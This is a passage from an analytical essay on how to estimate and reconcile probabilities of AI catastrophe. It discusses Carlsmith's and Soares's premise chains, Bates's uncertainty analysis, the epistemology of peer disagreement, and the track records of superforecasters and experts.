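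So omitted paths lower the estimated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster has written as a chain. A forecaster can check for this by writing one chain for each outcome and adding the probabilities. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival would have 72.5% left over and need to work out which futures were missing. Soares recommends comparing chains in this way. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (July 2022), he argued that most possible futures end in ruin and that people will avoid it only by following a narrow course. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

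*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many separate routes to disaster can have the opposite effect and overstate the risk. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is 18%. A forecaster who thinks 2% is too precise and rounds up to 10% will overstate the risk more than threefold, for much the same reason that Silver understated Trump's chances.

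Considering several routes to a bad outcome is still useful for choosing what to do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes different scenarios and warns that a remedy for one may worsen another. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies could make loss of control less likely but make it easier for a few people to seize power. If such a rule cut the first risk from 6% to 3% but raised the second from 2% to 4%, an estimate based only on the steps leading to loss of control would show the risk halving. The total risk would fall only from 8% to 7%, assuming the two never happen together.

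### Uncertain inputs and one best guess

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability, though he could have defended a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Alex Bates argued that replacing ranges with single numbers hides something important. He searched two online forums for models that assign a probability to each step toward an AI catastrophe. All eleven he found were either Carlsmith's model or reviews that put new numbers on it.

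Bates then asked 42 people for their estimates of similar steps. Ordinary ways of combining the answers gave a risk of roughly 10% to 50%. He instead treated each step as a range of possible values and calculated how the total would vary. This gave a best estimate of 1.6% and a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%.

The result is easier to follow with three steps. Suppose each has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, depending on facts that nobody knows yet, and that these facts are unrelated:

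| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

In half of these cases the risk is below 1%, because one unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely. But the average risk is 12.5%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the top row. Bates is therefore right that we could easily be in a low-risk world even if the average looks alarming.

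Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should still put the probability of catastrophe at 12.5%, because about 125 of every 1,000 worlds drawn at random from the table would end in catastrophe. Bates gets a lower figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying the odds from n equally likely cases and taking the nth root), which gives 3.2% for the table. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what could justify averaging over possible worlds in that way. Another replied that it's a good default for combining the forecasts of equally informed people. Combining forecasts is a different task, because people's forecasts are opinions about one world, while the table's rows are different ways the world might be.

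Bates acknowledged that his calculation also keeps Carlsmith's list of steps fixed. If the list omits some routes to catastrophe, adding detail about the ranges won't account for them. The shape of the result depends on whether the uncertainties about the steps are independent. In the earlier example of careless and careful people, all three steps are dangerous together or safe together, which raises the average to 36.5% but the geometric mean to only 4.9%.

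Bates's findings are more helpful for deciding what to research. If the risk is either very high or very low, it's worth a lot of research to find out which. The respondents who called themselves experts differed from the others mainly on whether people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI. They put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at about even. Evidence on that step could change more minds than another estimate of the overall risk.

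### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every number so far assumes that the argument behind it is basically sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to drop that assumption. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

They imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the report's own figure. Such flaws aren't rare. One statistical model they cite suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

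Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Nobody can be anywhere near that sure they haven't made a mistake, so the figure can't be used as a credence, although the collider may well have been safe.

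For AI, the hard part is choosing P(X | unsound). This is the credence someone would hold if they had never heard the argument, so a base rate is a natural choice. Suppose it is 4%, close to the arithmetic average Freitas-Groff got from his reference classes, and that any given argument has a 20% chance of being unsound:

| Estimate if the argument is sound | From the sound case | From the unsound case | Total |
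|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics in the 2023 study) | 0.10% | 0.80% | 0.90% |
| 5.1% (Carlsmith) | 4.1% | 0.80% | 4.9% |
| 77% (Soares) | 62% | 0.80% | 62% |

The sceptics' figure rises more than sevenfold, and most of the new total comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Carlsmith's barely changes because it was already near 4%. Soares' falls by 15 percentage points, because doubting an argument for near-certain disaster makes disaster less probable. The sceptics may reply that they have already allowed for error, in which case correcting for it again would count the same doubt twice. They could also offer two independent arguments, each supporting 0.12% and each with a 20% chance of being unsound. The chance that both were unsound would be only 4%. If one sound argument were enough to justify their figure, the total would then be 0.28%.

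### Whether any theory supports the steps

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether its theory is adequate, whether its model applies the theory properly, and whether the calculations are correct. For asteroids, the theory is gravity, the model is a set of positions, speeds and masses, and calculation errors are a real concern. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so nearly all the doubt about his argument concerns the theory and the model.

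In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think there is no adequate theory for calculating AI existential risk. They contrast it with a story in which Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. Holmes can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and everything except the jewel's location is predictable. They also accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, because it involves a purely physical system. But no tested model predicts the human choices that determine whether companies deploy a dangerous AI system and whether governments respond in time.

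Several theorems aim to prove versions of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which would give theoretical support to the claim that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these theorems. If he is right, Carlsmith's fourth step, like most of his other steps, rests on informal reasoning and on experiments with current systems.

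A defender can point out that people often have to make decisions without a tested theory. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch although they had no large statistical trials. Risk managers regularly rely on contested expert judgements, and waiting is also a choice. Carlsmith defends his numbers more modestly. He says they should be "held very lightly", but prefers them to a phrase like "significant risk", which two people can accept even if one means 1% and the other means 50%.

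This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. The Challenger engineers also had physical evidence about one part of a machine that had flown before. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, and worries that most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually concerned about it. His 5% summarises one informed person's judgement, and the missing theory is a reason to give it a lower P(sound) than an asteroid forecast.

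The list of steps can still be useful to someone who ignores the numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto separate claims so readers can look at the evidence for each one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in a similar argument, which begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals. A reader convinced by experiments that training reliably removes power-seeking, even when nobody is watching, might cut the probability of Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 20%, which would halve the overall probability to 2.6%. Someone with only a gut feeling of 5% would find it harder to say how much the same experiments should change that estimate.

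## When another forecaster's disagreement is evidence

Carlsmith and Soares discussed the argument in detail, yet Carlsmith gave the same three steps a combined probability of 4.6% and Soares gave them 77%. For someone who has arrived at 5% on their own, Soares's number is a reason to go higher if he knows something they don't, or if he is more likely to have judged the arguments correctly. They can't tell whether either is true from his number alone.

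### Why some people can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people must have equal credences about an event if they have the same prior and their current credences are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they would agree if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if their credences rest on quite different information.

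Suppose Mia and Leo have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Mia gives an event a 40% chance and Leo gives it 20%. Mia might have seen different things in the different situations that their common knowledge leaves open, but she would say 40% in all of them, because otherwise her 40% wouldn't be common knowledge. If the event has a 40% chance given each thing she might have seen, it has a 40% chance across the whole set of situations. By the same reasoning, Leo's 20% must also be the chance across that set. The same prior can't give the event two different chances across the same set, so Mia and Leo can't have common knowledge of these two forecasts.

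Two forecasters with the same prior can still disagree when each knows the other's probability. In a version of Aumann's own example, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and Mia and Leo each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. The card is a 1. Mia learns that it is a 1 or a 2, so she says 1/2. Leo learns only that it isn't a 4, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but Leo can't be sure that Mia knows his. For all he knows, the card is a 3, and then Mia would think it might be a 4, in which case Leo would be certain.

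The disagreement disappears if they announce their probabilities in turn. When Leo says 1/3, Mia learns that he has ruled out the 4. If the card were a 3, she would now know that and say 0. When she says 1/2 instead, Leo learns that the card is a 1 or a 2, so he moves to 1/2 as well.

People who exchange forecasts can take longer to agree when neither knows how much evidence the other has. Aumann imagines two people who privately toss the same coin and use Laplace's rule to predict the next toss. Someone who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3, as does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. Similarly, a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe could come from an afternoon's thought or ten years of research.

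In the 2023 study, the worried and sceptical groups knew each other's forecasts and argued for eight weeks, so secrecy can't explain why they finished at 20% and 0.12%. Aumann's first condition fails more obviously than his second, because the groups started from different reference classes. The second probably fails too, because it requires people to trust what others report. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases in working out probabilities.

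### Separate evidence and different priors

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". A forecast can therefore be very informative even if the forecaster gives no reasons.

Suppose two people share a prior of 10% for an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Each privately sees a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the two pieces are independent. Each therefore moves to odds of 3 to 9 and reports 25%. When they compare forecasts, each can infer that the other has seen evidence as strong as their own. They should both multiply by 3 again, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%. The general formula is

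new odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / shared prior odds

Dividing by the prior odds avoids counting the prior twice.

The answer is higher than either forecast, so no average of the two could produce it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this synergy. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague to check it independently. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. The doctor should become more confident, even though 96% is lower, because two people are unlikely to have made separate mistakes that led to the same dose.

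A 25% forecast of catastrophe can be a reason for more worry or less, depending on whether the forecasters' shared starting point was below or above 25%. The simplest version of the rule in Easwaran and colleagues' paper multiplies the two people's odds and treats 50% as neutral, so two forecasts of 25% count as evidence against catastrophe and bring the answer down to 10%.

The right response also depends on whether the evidence is really separate:

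| What the two people have | First forecast | Second forecast | After they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 10%, separate findings that both point to catastrophe | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Prior of 10%, separate findings that point in opposite directions | 25% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Prior of 10%, the same finding | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Priors of 10% and 1%, the same finding | 25% | 2.9% | No new fact for either |

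The second and fourth rows would look almost the same to an outsider, since in both one person says 25% and the other about 3%. But in the second row, each forecast gives the other person new information, and both should move to 10%. In the fourth, the first person could have calculated the second person's 2.9% in advance from his prior and the finding they both read, so she learns nothing more about AI from hearing it.

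Another forecaster's disagreement may tell a forecaster something about her own reasoning even when they have the same data. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists with identical data, which support a chance of rain of either 60% or 40%. Each is 75% confident in her own reading, so the one who reads the data as supporting 60% forecasts 55%, and the other forecasts 45%. Once they compare forecasts, neither reading is better supported, and both should say 50%. If both had said 55%, each could be 90% confident in the higher reading and should raise her forecast to 58%. Their agreement can't justify going above 60%, because neither has any data that the other lacks.

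### Treating a peer as an equal

Conciliationists think people should move substantially towards the view of someone they regard as equally reliable. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the strongest common version, the equal weight view. For Elga, a person counts a friend as a peer on a question if they think, before considering the question, that the two of them would be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. They should still think so when a disagreement arises. Richard Feldman similarly concludes that two peers who reach opposite verdicts should suspend judgement.

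In Elga's main argument, two friends watch a series of horse races and judge who won each one, but never learn the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 and her friend in about 30, and would conclude that she is the better judge. Elga thinks that conclusion would be absurd even if she is the better judge, because comparing her verdicts with her friend's gives her no evidence of it.

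The view doesn't require splitting the difference with everyone. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends divide a modest dinner bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first can reasonably trust her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that an answer she found insane was probably a mistake. If her friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has turned out wrong in about half of such disputes, she should go back to even odds between the two answers.

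Many people find the other side's numbers on AI ridiculous. A sceptic who finds 77% absurd has reason to discount it only if the claims they find absurd usually turn out to be false. The same applies to someone who finds 0.12% absurd.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view creates a problem for its own supporters, because many philosophers reject it. Someone who is 90% confident in the view and meets a peer who is 10% confident should, by the view's own standard, drop to 50%. This makes the view hard to hold with confidence, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

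### Standing by one's own assessment

Philosophers who defend steadfast views think it can be reasonable to keep one's opinion even when a peer disagrees. Elga quotes an early argument by Thomas Kelly that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which of them is more reasonable typically depends on which conclusion the evidence supports. If the evidence about AI supports 2%, and one reader says 2% while a careless one says 30%, it seems odd to tell both to adopt 16%, because the first has already assessed the evidence properly.

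Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, adds that under the equal weight view, people can make unreasonable beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. Suppose the evidence supports 2%, but two careless readers say 20% and 30%. If they both move to 25%, they have followed the rule, even though the evidence still supports 2%. Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the reasonable response depends on all the evidence a person has, including both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it.

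That is a convincing objection to looking only at opinions, but the careless reader feels just as sure of having read the evidence correctly. An observer who already knew the answer could use Kelly's earlier view to say who should give way, but the two readers can't. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a related problem. People who stand firm often claim that they have special evidence or that the other person has a systematic blind spot, but then they no longer regard that person as a peer.

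Yudkowsky and Soares take a steadfast position in the online supplement to their book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that "the quality of argumentation mostly speaks for itself" and that explanations of persistent disagreement should be an afterthought. They add that such wide disagreement suggests a field at an early stage, like alchemy, whereas nearly all Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe.

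The comparison of AI with alchemy is a fair reason to doubt anyone who claims that AI is well understood and safe. It also makes confident predictions of disaster harder to defend, because alchemists had no better theory for predicting explosions than for predicting gold.

### Who counts as a peer

If people had to give equal weight to every thoughtful person who disagreed with them, they would have to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial. Elga answers that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such questions, and that they can be right not to. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so even before thinking about abortion, she would expect Beth to get it wrong.

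Someone might object that Ann is assuming she is right about the related questions, and should set aside her views on those too. Elga replies that she would then have too little of her outlook left to form a definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view would not determine how much she should defer to Beth. He accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who already agree with them on related questions.

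People who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe often also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether greater intelligence brings power, and how governments would respond to an accident. Each can therefore give the other's forecast less weight, because each thinks the other is wrong about these related questions.

Forecasters who disagree about AI may also disagree about what makes a forecaster reliable. A superforecaster might point to a record of accurate short-run predictions, while an AI researcher might point to years of building AI systems. A philosopher might care more about who can follow an unfamiliar argument to its conclusion. All three tests are reasonable, and each favours the kind of person likely to propose it. Measured accuracy can help settle the disagreement only if both sides accept that accuracy on short-run questions carries over to questions about 2100.

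Elga's answer rescues his view but has a serious drawback, because it requires people to be most open-minded in narrow disputes, where they agree on nearly everything else, and may not require them to be open-minded at all in the deepest ones. But many AI disputes are at least partly narrow. Carlsmith and Soares agreed that AI systems might seek power and that governments often respond badly, and they differed only slightly over timing. Neither could easily dismiss the other by citing a long list of earlier errors.

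### Priors that could have been otherwise

People who can't find any difference in evidence often say that they simply have different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this is a much bigger claim than it sounds. He asks people to imagine what they would have believed before learning which priors they and everyone else would end up with. He calls this belief a pre-prior and says it should fit their actual prior in the following way:

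q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here p is the person's actual prior, q is their pre-prior, and E is the event. A person who starts with q and then learns which priors everyone received should arrive at p.

Suppose one person's prior for AI catastrophe is 20%, another's is 0.12%, and the first thinks chance could just as easily have swapped them. If the swap wouldn't change how dangerous AI is, the first person's pre-prior should give catastrophe the same probability in both cases. But Hanson's condition requires that probability to be 20% in one case and 0.12% in the other. To keep the 20%, the first person has to believe they would have received such a high prior only if AI was more dangerous.

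Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can explain the disagreement by saying that they inherited different temperaments. Genes for optimism pass to children at random, so the chance of inheriting one doesn't depend on whether the universe is infinite.

A student might join an effective altruism group because her roommate did, and come to find AI catastrophe plausible. With a different roommate, she might have joined a start-up and come to find the idea silly. AI would be equally dangerous in either case, so she has no reason to trust her prior more than the one she would have had at the start-up.

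Some origins produce better priors than others. Someone raised in a doomsday cult would have terrible priors, but that doesn't oblige people raised elsewhere to move their own priors towards the cult's. Hanson can accept this objection, because he concludes that people with different priors must also disagree about where priors come from, and be ready to defend their side. A sceptic might say that worried experts absorbed their views from a social movement, and a worried expert might say that superforecasters succeed by betting that little will change. Even if both are right, explaining the other's error gives neither a reason to trust their own prior.

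A more serious limitation is that Hanson's condition doesn't supply a number. Two people could be convinced by it that at least one of their priors is unjustified and still not know which one, or what to replace it with.

### How much of the AI dispute rests on private evidence

Most arguments about AI risk are public, which suggests that the dispute is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. The 2023 study is the best evidence for this. If private evidence explained the gap, the worried group would have had to hold facts with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 and fail to convey them in eight weeks. Koçak and colleagues also note that the exercise produced little convergence, as we would expect if people had already exchanged most of their facts and still disagreed about how to interpret them.

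However, forecasters don't always have the same evidence. Nobody has read everything that's public, and staff at AI companies also see how unreleased models behave. Some expertise is also hard to put into words. Easwaran and colleagues mention people who learn to tell male chicks from female ones but can't say which features they rely on. Two of them could look at the same chick and respond to different cues. An engineer who has trained many AI models may have a similar feel for how they go wrong, and her forecast might be the only way she can share it.

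Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently judged a question, their verdicts should far outweigh one's own. But AI forecasters read many of the same essays and talk to one another, so their judgments are not fully independent. Easwaran and colleagues show how much this dependence can matter. Suppose one person gives a claim 80%, and two others start at 60% each, compare notes and both move to 69%. If the first person treats the two reports of 69% as independent, she will reach 95%. Since each report already contains both people's evidence, she should count them as one, which takes her to 90%.

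Hanania asks what a non-expert should do when experts' answers, in a chart of 2022 results, run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes settle expert disagreements by multiplying odds, because this effectively adds each expert's evidence to the layperson's own. The method works well if the experts started with the same prior and then looked at different evidence. It would fail on the 2022 answers, because a single forecast of 100% would make the result 100% whatever the other experts said.

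The same doubt applies to asking experts to revise their answers after seeing one another's, as Saeri and colleagues did with the Delphi method. Aumann thought reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if their priors are innately different. In that case, the experts might converge without learning anything about AI.

A forecaster can handle the two sources of disagreement separately. Suppose she puts the probability at 2% and meets someone equally careful who puts it at 20%, which is about 12 times her odds. She should first ask for the other person's reasons and estimate the strength of any facts she hadn't considered. If those facts have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, they raise her estimate to 3%. The rest of the gap comes from their priors and how they read the evidence they share, so she then has to ask why her judgement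 should be better. If her only answer is that she happened to go into a different line of work, she has little reason to stay at 3%.

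## Which forecasters have earned more weight

Someone with no good reason to prefer her own judgement to another forecaster's can still check which of them has been right more often. Forecasts of extinction won't settle that question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander imagines people in 2100 asking who was right about AI, the experts who gave extinction a 3% chance or the superforecasters who gave it 0.4%. Survival would be 97% likely if the experts were right and 99.6% likely if the superforecasters were, so it would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

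A track record therefore has to come from other questions, and it helps only if the skill carries over. A doctor who predicts well which flu patients will recover may be no better than her colleagues at predicting the next pandemic. Arvind Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. But in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), he and Sayash Kapoor repeat their objection to estimates of existential risk.

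### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold distinctive views about long-run risks. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could explain the difference. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

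Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. For these questions, combining forecasts mattered much more than picking the right kind of forecaster.

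On AI, the experts did better. Three questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and a fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
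|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply them and conclude that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single finding with a ratio between 2 and 4. The experts were also surprised, though less so, since they gave these outcomes a 25% chance on average.

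Experts on climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the AI experts may not have understood their field especially well. Perhaps experts generally expect a lot of progress in whatever they work on, and AI happened to progress a lot.

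The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their long-run forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Listening only to the most accurate participants would therefore give no clear reason to worry more or less about AI. Skill may still be related to long-run forecasts, because with 38 questions and such small differences in accuracy, luck probably explains much of who scored best and could easily hide a modest link.

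The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome likely.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

A different crowd forecast 2025 benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of that year. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Many were early in their AI careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

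| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
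| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who fear AI catastrophe were roughly right about the benchmarks, and their big misses on AI's growth were underestimates. This is evidence against the idea that they must have an inflated view of the technology. But the results don't show that the fear is justified. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and too few sceptics took part in the survey to tell whether they would have done worse.

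The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel was slower to adjust. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. On that basis, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. According to a note on the post, the 33% was five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

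AI researchers have also changed their longer-range forecasts a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some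 stake in the result, but he also lists his own misses, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the solution.

However, benchmarks may overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares well-known projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that AI systems doing real research work can handle only much shorter tasks than the projections imply, and that the gap widened from June to October. The same forecaster could therefore expect too little progress on test scores and too much on useful work.

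### From faster progress to catastrophe

If superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, concluding that they also underestimated the danger requires several further claims: that the errors will continue, that better test scores bring better performance outside tests, that this performance gives someone (or an AI system) the means to kill on a huge scale, and that safeguards won't prevent it. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

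Specialists disagree about whether the errors will continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem. They argue that good forecasters should be wrong about one in 20 of the things they call 95% likely, and that the misses from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large miss because AI abilities rise together. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, fails for AI. It normally beats reasoning from a big idea, but in AI the idea that more computing power brings more ability has done better.

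The evidence from outside tests is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that AI revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so customers find the systems useful. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

There is some direct evidence about the means to cause mass harm. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters were right that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they hadn't expected models to meaningfully help people with only basic training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the annual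 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts thought this risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain ability tests. That supports the link between ability and harm, but it is itself a forecast, and an epidemic of that size would still be thousands of times smaller than an AI catastrophe.

Hardly any resolved questions bear on whether safeguards would fail, so the best we can do is ask how much forecasters would change their estimates of catastrophe if they were wrong about the speed of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster accepts the expert panel's medians for AI catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks slow progress is 75% likely and rapid progress 25%, her overall forecast is 4%. If she swaps those two probabilities because of the record of surprises, her forecast rises to 8%.

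Doubling a forecast matters, but it would close little of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. The tournament's two groups also still disagreed when both assumed AGI by 2070. So AI experts have earned somewhat more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but nobody has earned extra weight on how dangerous it will be at a given rate of improvement.

### Biases that each side alleges

Sceptics often say that experts on AI risk are a self-selected group, since people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it. The 2023 study also has a selection problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for their disagreement. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, while the worried group was made up entirely of experts. The gap between the worried group's 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how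 far a typical expert is from a typical superforecaster.

Skilled forecasters aren't always sceptical either. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before AI becomes that advanced. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the tournament's extinction figures, and forecasters who volunteer to think about AI risk may also be unusually worried. But that selection alone doesn't show that they are wrong. Some people join a field because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, just as some doctors specialise in a disease because they correctly think it is neglected.

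Staff at AI companies have a different problem, because they earn money if people believe that AI is powerful. Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, notes that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with his Newtonian method but was very successful at advertising the forecasts that came true. We can estimate how much to discount company leaders' predictions about timing. By Todd's count, someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. We can't make a similar correction to their claims about danger, because a company might exaggerate the danger to make its products sound impressive or play it down to avoid regulation, and nobody has measured which tendency is stronger.

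Critics say superforecasters have succeeded by betting on continuity. The tournament's resolved questions partly support this, since assuming no change did so well on them. A forecaster with this habit would score well in most years but fail at a sharp break such as an AI catastrophe. Alexander also points out that participants had little reason to think hard about the difference between 0.4% and 3%, because it would hardly affect their prize money or reputation. He doesn't think this explains the result away, because many of the same people answered easier questions sensibly.

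Both camps also share sources within their own ranks, and superforecasters tend to share methods and base rates as well. When people's errors are correlated, adding more of them helps much less than it seems to. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

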